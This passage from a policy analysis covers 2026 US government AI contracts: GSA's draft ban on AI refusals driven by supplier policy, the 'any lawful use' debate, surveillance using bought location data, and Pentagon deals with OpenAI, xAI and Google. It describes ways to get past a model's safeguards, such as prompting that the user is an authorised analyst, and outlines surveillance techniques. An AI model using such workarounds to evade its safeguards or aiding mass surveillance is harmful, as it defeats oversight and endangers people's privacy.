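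Whether the ban applied would have depended on why the system declined a request:

| Reason for the refusal | Effect of the March draft |
|---|---|
| A filter enforces the supplier's own policy | Banned. Someone with control of the filter must change it. |
| Instructions tell the model to follow the supplier's or contractor's own policy | Banned. The operator must change the instructions. |
| A filter or instruction prevents a use that U.S. law forbids | Allowed. The licence covers only lawful purposes. |
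| The agency set up the filter, for example to reject personal data | Allowed. The policy belongs to the agency. |
| The model lacks the ability to do the task | Allowed. No policy is involved. |
| Training has made the model likely to decline | Unclear. The supplier need not retrain the model, but the refusal might still break the ban. |

Baker Botts and Gibson Dunn both concluded that GSA was mainly targeting filters and instructions. Gibson Dunn doubted that the distinction between these and the model itself would matter much in practice. One reason is that developers often use filters and training to enforce the same policy. If a supplier removes a filter that blocks questions about explosives, the model may still refuse to answer them because of its training. The user sees a refusal either way and usually cannot tell what caused it.

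The draft does not make clear whether it bans refusals that come from training. They may be exempt, because only retraining can reliably remove them. Or they may still break the ban, in which case the supplier must do whatever it can without retraining, such as adding an instruction that the user is an authorised government analyst or switching the agency to an existing version of the model that declines less often. The wording gives some support to the stricter reading, because GSA banned refusals by the "AI System" as a whole and exempted the supplier only from changing the model. But a supplier could reply that a tendency to refuse learned in training is no longer a "policy".

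If trained refusals were exempt, a supplier that wanted to keep a restriction would have a reason to train it into the model. Training it in would make the restriction harder for an agency to remove and harder to adjust for customers with good reasons for an exception.

GSA also did not define "discretionary". A safeguard that federal law requires is clearly not discretionary, but many suppliers must also follow state and foreign laws. Baker Botts argued, for example, that GSA's draft would prohibit the safeguards that the European Union's AI Act requires on high-risk systems. The draft's text does not go that far. A supplier could argue that a policy it adopted to obey European law was not discretionary, at least for a system it sold in both markets. An agency could answer that no law required the supplier to apply European rules to an American customer.

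Some refusals exist because a supplier has found that its model gives unreliable answers on a subject. The draft also required truthful answers, and Baker Botts warned that a supplier might break this rule by removing such refusals. Suppliers could probably manage this conflict in most cases by letting the model answer with a warning, since GSA required only "commercial efforts" at truthfulness and wanted systems to acknowledge uncertainty. A warning would help much less if the system were carrying out a task on its own, with nobody reading its answers.

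The ban seems to have extended to actions by AI agents, because GSA defined "Data Outputs" to include any "action produced by the AI System". An agent that declined to send an email or change a database could therefore have broken the ban.

### Changing the terms in an individual order

Paragraph (j) allowed an agency and a contractor to "bilaterally supplement or revise" paragraphs (d), (f), (g) and (h) when the agency placed an order. Paragraph (d) contained both the licence and the ban on refusals, so an agency could have agreed to a narrower licence or accepted some of a supplier's restrictions.

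For example, a developer might have offered the Department of Education a model on condition that the department not use it to monitor students' private messages. Under (j), the department could have written that condition into its order, and the condition would have applied even if such monitoring were legal. The Pentagon had refused to let Anthropic keep its two restrictions, whereas GSA would have left this kind of decision to the agency placing the order.

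An agency had some reason to agree, because OMB's M-25-22 favoured licences limited to the intended use. An agency that wanted a system only to summarise documents would have lost little by giving up the right to use it for anything else.

But the supplier would have needed consent from each agency that placed an order. Without it, the full licence would have applied, as the contractor had already agreed in its MAS contract. Agencies use the MAS partly to avoid such negotiations, so a busy contracting officer might well have declined. A large developer might have had enough bargaining power to insist, but a small reseller probably would not.

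Paragraph (j) would have let the parties "supplement" the licence as well as narrow it, so an agency could have asked for stricter terms, such as an order requiring the supplier to retrain its model to reduce refusals. The supplier could have declined, but it might have lost the order.

The parties could not use (j) to change the precedence rule, the contractor's responsibility for its AI supplier, the American AI requirement or the neutrality rules. Only the parties to the order could make changes under (j), so the AI supplier would have had no say in them unless it held the contract itself.

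Even a restriction that an agency accepted would have been hard to monitor. GSA's draft required "eyes off" handling of government data, so people at the supplier could look at prompts and answers only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. The supplier would have had to log each time they did so and let the government see the log, and it could not have used government data to inform its business decisions. These rules would have protected sensitive information, but they would also have made it difficult for a supplier to find out whether an agency was following the restrictions it had accepted. Because these rules were also in paragraph (d), the parties could have agreed on some form of monitoring.

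### Other duties

**American AI.** The draft allowed contractors to use only AI systems "developed and produced in the United States" and banned AI components made, developed or controlled by non-U.S. entities. OMB's M-25-22 had told agencies only to use American AI as much as possible. Baker Botts described a typical system that would be hard to classify: a U.S. company develops the model, but workers in Kenya label the training data, laboratories around the world contribute open-source components and a factory in Taiwan makes the chips. GSA gave no test for whether such a system was American. Crowell & Moring asked whether GSA would borrow the "substantial transformation" test from trade law or apply a stricter one.

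**Foreign rules.** Within 30 days of winning a contract, a contractor would have to disclose every AI system it used to perform the work and say whether anyone had changed those systems to comply with a "non-U.S. federal government or commercial compliance or regulatory framework". Gibson Dunn's lawyers read this phrase as including American state laws as well as European ones. GSA's draft did not forbid such changes, but the disclosures could have helped an agency find refusals that a supplier had introduced for European customers.

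**Neutrality.** Contractors would have to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed the Unbiased AI Principles from President Trump's July 2025 order, and could not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the systems' answers. The Decoder objected that a ban on favouring diversity programmes was itself an ideological requirement. If an agency ended a contract because the contractor had not followed the principles, the contractor would have to pay "reasonable decommissioning costs", which GSA did not define. GSA set no such penalty for breaking the ban on refusals.

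**Weaker guardrails.** A contractor would have had seven days to tell the government after identifying a change that materially weakened "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints impacting lawful usage". The same deadline would have applied to changes that made answers more biased or less truthful. GSA's ban on refusals would itself have removed some guardrails, but an agency could reasonably want both the ban and the notices, because it might depend on guardrails that did not block its lawful requests.

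**Changes to models and service providers.** Before withdrawing a model that an agency was using, the contractor would have to make a "reasonable effort" to offer its replacement alongside it. The overlap would last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. The contractor would also have to give 30 days' notice before adding a service provider or materially changing an existing one.

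**Government testing.** Agencies could run their own automated tests on a system at any time, and the contractor would have to provide the tools. The tests could measure bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else the government chose, presumably including how often a system refused lawful requests. Agencies did not have to show suppliers the tests or explain their methods. They could also suspend use of a system until the supplier had fixed any "performance issues", another term that GSA did not define.

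The remaining duties mostly concerned data and security. Contractors and their AI suppliers could not train models on government data for other customers or for commercial purposes. They would have to keep government data separate from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ended. The government would own any customised version of a model that a supplier developed for it under the contract. Suppliers would have to report security incidents within 72 hours. If a system worked in several steps, it would have to summarise those steps so that officials could check how it had reached an answer.

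### A small firm and its AI supplier

Baker Botts illustrated the difficulty for smaller contractors with a hypothetical 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) through its MAS contract. The tool depends on another company's AI model, which it reaches through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The contractor accepted the AI supplier's standard terms by clicking a button and cannot negotiate them.

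By accepting the March clause, the firm would give VA the right to use the AI system for any lawful government purpose. It would also promise that the system would not refuse requests because of discretionary policies, and it would take responsibility for the AI supplier's compliance. The supplier would have made no promises to VA and might not know that VA was using its model.

Suppose a VA employee asks the tool to summarise a veteran's medical file, which describes a suicide attempt, and the tool declines. The request is lawful, so VA complains to the firm. The firm's next step depends on the cause:

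- The firm may have instructed the model to avoid medical subjects. It can rewrite its instructions the same day.
- The supplier may have a filter that blocks text about self-harm. The March draft would ban this refusal and hold the firm responsible for it, but only the supplier can change the filter.
- The supplier may have trained the model to be cautious about self-harm. The firm cannot retrain the model, and the draft does not require anyone to do so. The firm could rewrite its instructions to explain that the user is a VA employee handling medical records, but the model might still decline.

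The supplier may not explain why its model refuses a request, so the firm may not know whether a filter or the model's training caused the refusal. The firm could not then tell whether it was in breach.

A conflict over the usage policy could be worse for the firm. Suppose the supplier prohibits customers from using its model to decide who receives public benefits, and VA wants the tool to recommend which disability claims to approve. If that use is lawful, VA's contract with the firm entitles it to that use. The supplier can then close the firm's account for breaking its terms. The firm would still owe VA a working tool but no longer have a model to run it on.

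Several of the firm's other promises would depend on information that only the supplier has. The firm would need to know whether a foreign company had developed any of the model's components and whether the supplier had altered the model to comply with European law. It would also have to warn VA before making a material change to the AI service, but the supplier might update the model without telling its customers. The firm's compliance with the ban on training with VA's documents would also depend on what the supplier did with them after receiving them.

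If the firm got any of this wrong, Baker Botts warned, it could face a claim under the False Claims Act as well as a contract dispute. Under that act, a company that knowingly bills the government while breaking an important condition of payment can owe triple damages. Private individuals, including employees, can bring these cases on the government's behalf, and they filed 1,297 in the 2025 fiscal year. Baker Botts based its warning partly on M-26-04, in which OMB called compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment". But that memorandum covers the Unbiased AI Principles, not refusals. As Baker Botts acknowledged in its notes, the Supreme Court has held that the government cannot make a condition material merely by labelling it so. The risk would be greatest if the firm knew that its supplier was breaking the clause and kept billing the government.

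The firm could look for a supplier that would negotiate, or run a model with published weights on its own computers. Running its own model would give it control over the filters and instructions, and perhaps let it retrain the model, but the firm would need the staff and equipment and would still have to show that the model was American. The firm could also ask VA, under paragraph (j), to limit the licence to what the supplier's terms allowed and accept the supplier's filters. If VA agreed, the disputes over the medical file and the disability claims would largely disappear. VA could not use (j) to excuse the firm from the ban on foreign components or from its responsibility for the supplier.

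## Arguments for and against "any lawful use"

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic and GSA's March draft set off a public debate that ran through the spring of 2026. Supporters of "any lawful use" terms argued that elected officials, rather than suppliers, should choose among the government's lawful options. Opponents doubted that the law limited AI enough. Both arguments depend on what "lawful" covers and who can enforce it.

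### What "lawful" refers to

Neither Hegseth nor GSA defined "lawful". Several kinds of rules limit what an agency may do, and some are much easier to change than others.

| Kind of rule | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches | Congress and the states, by amendment; courts decide how it applies |
| Statute | The Stored Communications Act of 1986 | Congress |
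| Regulation | The Federal Acquisition Regulation | The agencies responsible, usually after public comment |
| Internal directive | The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons | The department itself |

Unlike a use that breaks a statute, a use that breaks only an internal directive might still count as lawful, because a directive is a department's instruction to its own staff.

This matters most for autonomous weapons. The Astral Codex Ten guest post *All Lawful Use*, written anonymously in consultation with an expert in national security law, says its authors knew of no statute specifically on such weapons, only Pentagon Directive 3000.09. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon decides what is appropriate and can rewrite the directive, and officials have since ordered a revision.

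The uses allowed by an "any lawful use" term therefore change as the rules change, unless the contract specifies the rules as of a particular date. The contract wording that OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use its AI for "all lawful purposes" but cites the version of the directive dated 25 January 2023. OpenAI said this would preserve the current limits even if the Pentagon relaxed its policy. The guest authors doubted it because the general permission at the start of the wording has no date.

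The law can also become stricter. If Congress bans a use, an "any lawful use" term stops covering it, and nobody has to renegotiate the contract.

### Who should decide

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Anthropic's appeals court case. In August, after another court had ruled for Anthropic, AFPI senior fellow Joel Thayer summed up the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He wrote that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but it should not become part of military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". In his view, decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the President and the public.

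Allison-Hope and Levine (2026), in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of 'All Lawful Use'*, opposed "any lawful use" terms but saw their appeal, acknowledging that governments have legal duties to protect their citizens' rights, while companies answer to shareholders. They objected that national law can fall short of international human rights standards, that some governments show little intention of obeying their own laws, and that a company that accepts the term in the United States will find it harder to refuse other governments. They wanted companies to follow human rights standards instead.

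Their second objection supports usage policies less than it seems to, because a government that ignores statutes is unlikely to respect a software licence. The supplier would also need technical controls.

Thayer's opponents also accept that an agency can buy from another supplier. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group that supported Anthropic in court, conceded that the government may decline to contract with companies that cannot meet its terms. A supplier's restriction is part of an offer, which the agency can refuse. Calling the restriction a "veto" is fairer once the agency depends on the system and has no ready replacement.

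In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman objected to settling these questions by contract at all, because contracts bind only the parties who sign them and do not go through public debate as statutes do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced changes to the company's Pentagon agreement by posting an internal memo on X after a public backlash. Tillipman's criticism applies to Anthropic's restrictions as well as to the Pentagon's demand, since neither came from a legislature.

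Many critics therefore wanted Congress to decide. *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case* (Huddleston 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, proposed rules on how agencies use the data they hold, limits on buying data from brokers, and warrants or similar approval for some uses of technology. But legislation takes time, and agencies were signing AI contracts in the meantime.

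### Losing the system mid-mission

AFPI also argued that a supplier creates an operational risk if it can withhold or alter a critical system, even if it does not intend sabotage. Tillipman thought the Pentagon had accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk of a supplier disabling its system during an operation. That risk becomes more serious as the military depends more on a system. Tillipman cited a *Washington Post* report that commanders relied so heavily on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it.

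But a written restriction cannot by itself make a system unavailable during a mission. Users lose the system if the supplier cuts off access or the system refuses a request. Standard federal contracts already require suppliers to keep working during a dispute, and an agency can test for refusals beforehand. Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon agreement, however, was an "other transaction", a more flexible type of agreement in which the two sides have to negotiate any duty to keep working.

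The risk of losing service is therefore a better argument for guaranteeing continued service than for allowing any lawful use. Even with that guarantee, a restriction could cause delay if a commander had to wait for a lawyer to interpret the contract.

### One standard or many policies

A single "any lawful use" standard would probably be easier to administer than many company policies. According to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), a supplier's rights depend on how the government buys the system, the type of contract and its terms. An official who manages five AI products may have to check five usage policies before approving a new task. Agencies must already follow the law, so a contract that refers only to the law adds nothing for them to check.

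But a standard list of forbidden uses would be just as uniform. GSA's March draft would also have left contractors with much of the work, because they would have had to reconcile the government's terms with those of their AI suppliers. It would have allowed changes to the terms in individual orders, which would have brought back some of the variety.

### Whether existing law prevents abuse

Supporters answered fears of abuse by pointing to the limits that already bind the government. *Frontier AI, Anthropic, and the Limits of Vendor Power in War*, from the commentator's newsletter Amuse on X, listed the Constitution, statutes, treaty obligations and the chain of command, and argued that a private company's ethics should not be added to them. OpenAI argued more mildly that existing laws "heavily restrict" domestic surveillance by the Pentagon.

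Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), disagreed. They argued in a brief supporting Anthropic, *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), that privacy law is decades behind the technology. With AI, an agency can do in moments analysis that might once have taken people weeks or months.

An "any lawful use" term preserves legal limits on surveillance but not the practical ones that AI removes. The cost of surveillance used to protect people even where the law did not. A guest post on Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an agency looking for mentions of a dissident. Without AI, the agency could search a huge collection of messages for the person's name, but it could not pay people to read every message for indirect references. An AI system could read them all and even estimate each citizen's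 loyalty.

The executive branch also decides for itself what the law allows, sometimes in secret. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, government lawyers secretly approved the National Security Agency's (NSA's) warrantless wiretapping and the CIA's torture programme, and the public did not see their reasoning for years. The government also secretly interpreted a law on records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations as covering almost every American phone call record. The NSA collected those records for nearly a decade before Congress ended the programme.

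Ordinary words can have unexpected meanings in surveillance law. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let the government target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The ACLU and CDT said it had nearly 300,000 targets. Officials called the Americans' messages they collected along the way "incidental". The section lapsed on 12 June 2026, but Resch writes in *Surveillance for Sale* that collection approved earlier can probably continue until about March 2027.

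Supporters can answer that a company has no better claim to interpret the rules, and that its own restrictions may be vague. The ACLU and CDT noted reports that Anthropic had not objected to the use of its AI on information collected under FISA, and said this raised questions about what the company meant by "mass domestic surveillance". A specific ban would still let the supplier object to a use without first proving it illegal.

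Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit, told GSA in a comment on the civilian draft that allowing all lawful use would remove "one of the last public safeguards we have against tyranny", according to Ho (2026), a blogger who summarised some of the comments. That overstates what usage policies can do, because a supplier's policy applies only to its own customers and the supplier can change it.

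### What suppliers know, and whether they would leave

Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly because he considered current models too unreliable. A developer may know about weaknesses that a customer has not found. Huddleston shared his concern and wanted an accountable human involved in decisions to kill, but she warned against rules so broad that they blocked other military uses of AI.

Unreliable AI can also do harm outside war. The ACLU and CDT counted at least 12 people whom American police wrongfully arrested after relying on mistaken face recognition matches.

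An agency may reply that it can run its own tests and knows more about its work than the supplier does. According to Tillipman, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the Pentagon would listen to their technical advice, but added, "You do not get to make operational decisions". Both sides therefore accept that suppliers should warn of weaknesses, but they disagree about whether the customer may ignore the warning.

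Doubts about reliability may justify only a temporary restriction, which the supplier could lift once its system passed suitable tests. Greater accuracy would not answer the objection to mass surveillance, because it would make the surveillance more effective.

Some suppliers may also leave the market. According to Ho, the software trade group BSA warned that GSA's draft would increase suppliers' legal liability and make buying AI more expensive and less competitive. BSA's members include OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM, so it was defending their commercial interests. But the draft imposed duties that some contractors could not meet.

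The Pentagon's experience suggests that the largest developers would be slower to leave. OpenAI accepted the term within days, and Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the government "We'll do whatever you want". But OpenAI kept its technical safeguards, some of which GSA's draft might have banned. Small firms that depend on another company's model would have had more reason to leave.

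### Who could challenge a use

The supplier could object, but Tillipman warned that a dispute might take months or years, and the agency would have finished what it was doing by then. Under an "any lawful use" term, the supplier would also have to show that the use was illegal. It might never learn about the use, particularly on a classified network.

People under surveillance would have a stronger interest in suing but would face other obstacles. The ACLU and CDT said the government routinely argues that such people cannot show that it watched them. If they find public evidence, the government may claim that the case would expose state secrets. The groups cited *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) and *Wikimedia Foundation v. NSA* (2021), in which these obstacles defeated challenges to NSA surveillance.

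Criminal defendants can ask a court to exclude evidence from an illegal search, but only if they know about the search. Investigators sometimes hide the original source by finding the same evidence again in another way, a practice called "parallel construction". A court can also admit evidence from a search it finds unconstitutional. In the Chatrie case, a trial judge found that a warrant for phone location data "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

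Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, can obtain records that outsiders cannot, but they can only recommend changes. Congress can hold hearings, cut funding or change the law. Neither is likely to stop a secret use while it is happening, so the agency's own lawyers and managers provide most of the protection then.

### A test case: profiles from bought location data

Suppose a federal law enforcement agency buys a year of location data from millions of Americans' phones. It asks an AI system to find the phones that regularly appear at political protests, identify their owners, and write a profile of each owner's home, workplace, friends and habits. The agency has no warrant and suspects none of these people of a crime.

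The data is easy to buy. Resch describes two main sources. Data brokers pay app developers to include code that sends users' locations to the brokers, and automated ad auctions broadcast phone locations to potential bidders. Venntel, a broker that sold to several federal agencies, advertised data from more than 250 million devices and about 15 billion location points a day.

Brokers usually label the data with a phone's advertising ID instead of its owner's name, but this does little to hide the owner's identity. A phone that spends every night at one address and every weekday at one office usually belongs to one identifiable person. In a 2013 study, knowing where a person was at four different times was enough to single out 95 percent of the 1.5 million people in the dataset. AI could match the phones to names and add information from other sources at a scale that human analysts could not.

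**The Fourth Amendment.** Courts have not settled whether the agency needs a warrant. In two 1970s cases, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not protect bank records or dialled phone numbers that people had shared with a company. The Court limited this "third-party doctrine" in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which held that the government generally needs a warrant to demand a week or more of location records from a phone company.

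On 29 June 2026, after the spring debate, the Court extended that protection in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery had used a warrant to make Google provide location data for phones near the scene. The Court ruled that this was a search, even though the data covered a short period and Google held it. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

Neither ruling decided what happens when the government buys the data. Agencies have offered several reasons why they need no warrant:

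- The Defense Intelligence Agency called *Carpenter* a "narrow" ruling that did not address data purchases.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, suggested that a seller's consent might be enough and that intelligence work might be exempt.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) argued that *Carpenter* did not apply to data tied to advertising IDs, because they are not names or phone numbers.

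Lawyers had disputed this reasoning for years. Rahbar (2022) argued in *Laundering Data* that the purchases violate *Carpenter*. The Treasury's inspector general for tax also warned that courts might extend *Carpenter* to the kind of data the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had used, according to Reason's *So Long as You Carry a Cellphone, the Government Can Track You*.

*Chatrie* strengthens these objections. The Court said that people do not give up their privacy just by using their phones in ordinary ways, which seems equally true of someone whose weather app sells their location. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) argued that it would make little sense for privacy protection to depend on whether the government paid for the data. But the Court also described the intrusion as occurring when police "demand the information", so the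 government can argue that a voluntary sale is different.

The Stored Communications Act restricts how the government obtains data from communications and remote computing companies, but not from data brokers. The Pentagon reads the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act as not covering data purchases either. *End-Running Warrants*, a law review article, concludes that such purchases do not violate existing statutes.

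The Privacy Act of 1974 may still limit what the agency does with the profiles. It requires agencies to give public notice of systems in which they look up Americans by name or another identifier, and it generally prohibits them from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as by protesting. But it makes an exception for authorised law enforcement activity, which the agency would probably rely on.

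Members of Congress have tried to close the gap. The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), a bill published by Senator Ron Wyden's office, would bar federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers. In April, Representative Warren Davidson proposed banning federal purchases of Americans' private data (*Davidson Introduces Amendment to FISA Reauthorization to Protect Americans’ Data*, 2026). Resch reports that Congress enacted none of these reforms.

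**Internal rules.** Agencies do not always follow their own privacy policies. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) found in 2023 that ICE, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and the Secret Service had bought phone location data without completing the required privacy reviews. CBP logged more than 55,000 searches, and one employee had used the data to track coworkers. ICE said in January 2024 that it had stopped using such data, but in autumn 2025 it signed a $2.3 million contract for tools that included phone tracking.

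The agency in the example could therefore decide that the project was lawful, and no court ruling on purchased data would clearly contradict it. Choosing people because they had protested would make the project harder to defend, because it would also raise a First Amendment problem. But under an "any lawful use" term, the supplier could object only by showing that the project was unlawful.

A usage policy that banned mass surveillance of Americans would let the supplier object without waiting for the courts to settle the Fourth Amendment question. How much it helped would depend on the wording. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reported that OpenAI's original Pentagon agreement mentioned only "private information", which did not rule out bought data. On 2 March, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the two sides added a ban on domestic surveillance that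 expressly covered "commercially acquired" personal information.

That wording would fit the protest example well, because the agency is tracking Americans on purpose. The added text is more limited in other cases because it prohibits "deliberate" tracking and says the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* questioned what this meant for Americans whose information turns up in large datasets. An analyst could ask about foreign visitors, receive profiles of Americans as well, and argue that surveilling the Americans was unintentional.

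A usage policy would not stop the agency from buying the data. The agency could also use another company's AI or an older tool such as Locate X, which lets users draw a shape on a map, see which phones were inside it and follow them elsewhere. If the supplier could not see what the agency was doing, the policy would work only if officials chose to obey it. It would still give a cautious official a clear reason to say no, and might keep the agency from using the best available model.

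### How far the arguments apply to civilian agencies

The democratic argument applies to civilian agencies too, because their leaders also answer to the President and Congress. But Congress gives most of them specific tasks, so they have less need for contracts that permit any lawful use.

The risk of losing a system at a critical moment is usually less serious. If an AI tool won't summarise a grant application, an employee can read it. Exceptions include disaster response and law enforcement operations, but an agency could negotiate guarantees for those without requiring them from every supplier.

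Civilian agencies are also generally more open than the military, partly because OMB requires inventories and appeals. Someone who loses a benefit because of an AI error will at least know they lost it. But a later administration could weaken some of OMB's requirements without asking Congress, much as the Pentagon can rewrite its weapons directive.

Federal law enforcement is much less open about buying data than the intelligence agencies are. In September 2026, ODNI published its first report on the intelligence agencies' purchases of commercial data, including statistics and some of the spending. Sherman (2026) argued in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that the report widened the gap between the two, and called on Congress to require similar disclosures from law enforcement.

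The surveillance argument is at least as strong for these agencies as for the Pentagon. The FBI told the Senate in March that it was still buying location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). Engadget's *Don’t be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data* lists DHS, CBP, the Secret Service and the IRS among the other buyers. CBP already uses a predictive program to flag drivers with "suspicious" travel patterns so that agents can stop them. Allison-Hope and Levine wrote that federal agents had used AI and other tools to track migrants and protesters in Minnesota.

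These agencies can question, arrest, deport or tax the people in their databases, powers that the military rarely has over Americans. OpenAI's surveillance restriction is in its Pentagon contract, so it does not bind these agencies. Under GSA's March draft, a supplier that wanted the same limit on civilian use would have had to negotiate it separately for each order.

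## Military and intelligence contracts after March 2026

The Pentagon kept seeking "any lawful use" terms after its break with Anthropic, and several of Anthropic's competitors accepted them. Those companies retained different amounts of control over how their models respond to requests. OpenAI published part of its contract, but most public information about the other agreements comes from officials and news reports.

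| Supplier | What the Pentagon may do | Who controls the technical safeguards | Public contract text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 27 February | Use the system for "all lawful purposes", with some limits | OpenAI | Excerpts |
| xAI, before OpenAI | Reportedly much the same | Reportedly settled between the two sides | None known |
| Google, 27 April | Use the system for "any lawful government purpose" | Google, which must adjust them on request | None, because the details are classified |
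| Eight companies, May | "Lawful operational use" | Unknown | Only that phrase |

### OpenAI

On 27 February, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon covering classified systems. The published wording allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI also announced three "red lines" that rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

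The contract wording is weaker than the red lines. The red line on weapons has no exceptions, but the contract bars the system from "independently direct[ing] autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Department of War's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which may not amount to control. If a commander launched a drone that finds and attacks tanks in a chosen area without further instructions, the Pentagon could argue that the commander used appropriate judgment in choosing the area and the time. If no other rule required human control of each attack, the contract would let OpenAI's system direct the drone.

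The limit on high-stakes decisions has the same weakness, because it covers only decisions that existing rules require a human to approve. OpenAI also barred domestic law enforcement uses "except as permitted by" the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws. The act restricts the use of the military as a police force. These limits are binding on the Pentagon, but they mostly repeat rules it already had to follow.

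The ban on intentional domestic surveillance that OpenAI announced on 2 March covers purchased data, which existing law does not clearly do. The Pentagon thereby gave OpenAI some of what Anthropic had wanted, three days after Anthropic's deadline. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) reported on 3 March that OpenAI and the Pentagon had not yet formally signed the revision.

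OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The contract wording OpenAI published does not include that limit, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is binding.

The published wording only partly supports OpenAI's claim that the current limits would survive a change of policy. The sentence about testing cites the weapons directive with its 2023 date, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. If the Pentagon rewrote the directive to require less human control, it could argue that the old testing rules still applied but the old rules on human control did not.

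OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards than on these written limits. It runs its models in the cloud with what it calls a "safety stack", which includes classifiers (programs that can flag or block certain requests and answers). It says it keeps "full discretion" over the stack, will not supply models without guardrails, and will involve its own security-cleared staff. Anthropic had relied on written restrictions alone, whereas OpenAI agreed to broad legal permission but kept the ability to block some of the uses it had permitted.

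OpenAI argues that its cloud-only rule also prevents fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model running on the weapon itself. Anthropic had rejected that argument in its own talks.

OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke it, "as with any contract". But standard federal terms do not let a supplier leave a contract during a dispute, so OpenAI's right to terminate depends on parts of the contract that it has not published.

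### xAI and Google

xAI had already agreed to put its Grok models on classified systems. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, wrote on X that the Pentagon's terms cited "certain existing legal authorities" and included "mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms". According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, both OpenAI and xAI accepted those terms, which Lewin called a compromise that Anthropic had rejected. Lewin did not describe the safety mechanisms, so xAI may have less control over its safeguards than OpenAI does.

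If Lewin's account is right, the Pentagon offered Anthropic more than a bare "any lawful use" term. But citing existing law would not have addressed Anthropic's objection that existing law allows too much surveillance.

Google amended its existing Pentagon contract on 27 April to make its Gemini models available on classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The technology news site The Information reported that the Pentagon could use the models for "any lawful government purpose". Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) notes that the military uses classified networks for work that includes mission planning and weapons targeting.

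The details of Google's contract are classified. According to an anonymous source cited in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the two sides agreed that the Pentagon "should not" use Google's AI for mass surveillance within the United States, or for autonomous weapons, "without appropriate human oversight and control". On one reading, the oversight condition applies to surveillance as well as weapons, so the Pentagon could conduct mass surveillance if a person supervised it. "Should not" may also express an intention rather than a ban. The source said Google has no veto over how the government uses its technology, which suggests the limits have little force.

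Google also gave up more control over how its models respond than OpenAI did. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. For example, a filter might block a military planner's request for help with a strike on a weapons factory because it mentions explosives. If the planner's department asked for the filter to be changed, Google would have to change it, while OpenAI could refuse. In this respect, Google's agreement resembles GSA's March draft, which would have banned refusals based on a supplier's own policies. The reports mention only "settings", so Google may not have to retrain its models.

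Google still chooses which Pentagon projects to join, but this does not limit how the Pentagon uses Gemini. In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after an internal ethics review.

### The agreements of May

In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". They were SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

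The phrase shows that the Pentagon had made lawfulness the common standard across its largest AI suppliers. By May it could choose among several of them for classified work. Because the phrase leaves out "any" and "all", it does not show that every company gave up its own restrictions. OpenAI, for example, could have agreed to these terms and kept the limits it announced in March.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

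On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), on AI for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security work. It does not contain the phrase "any lawful use". It focuses on whether a company can interfere with a system the government is using.

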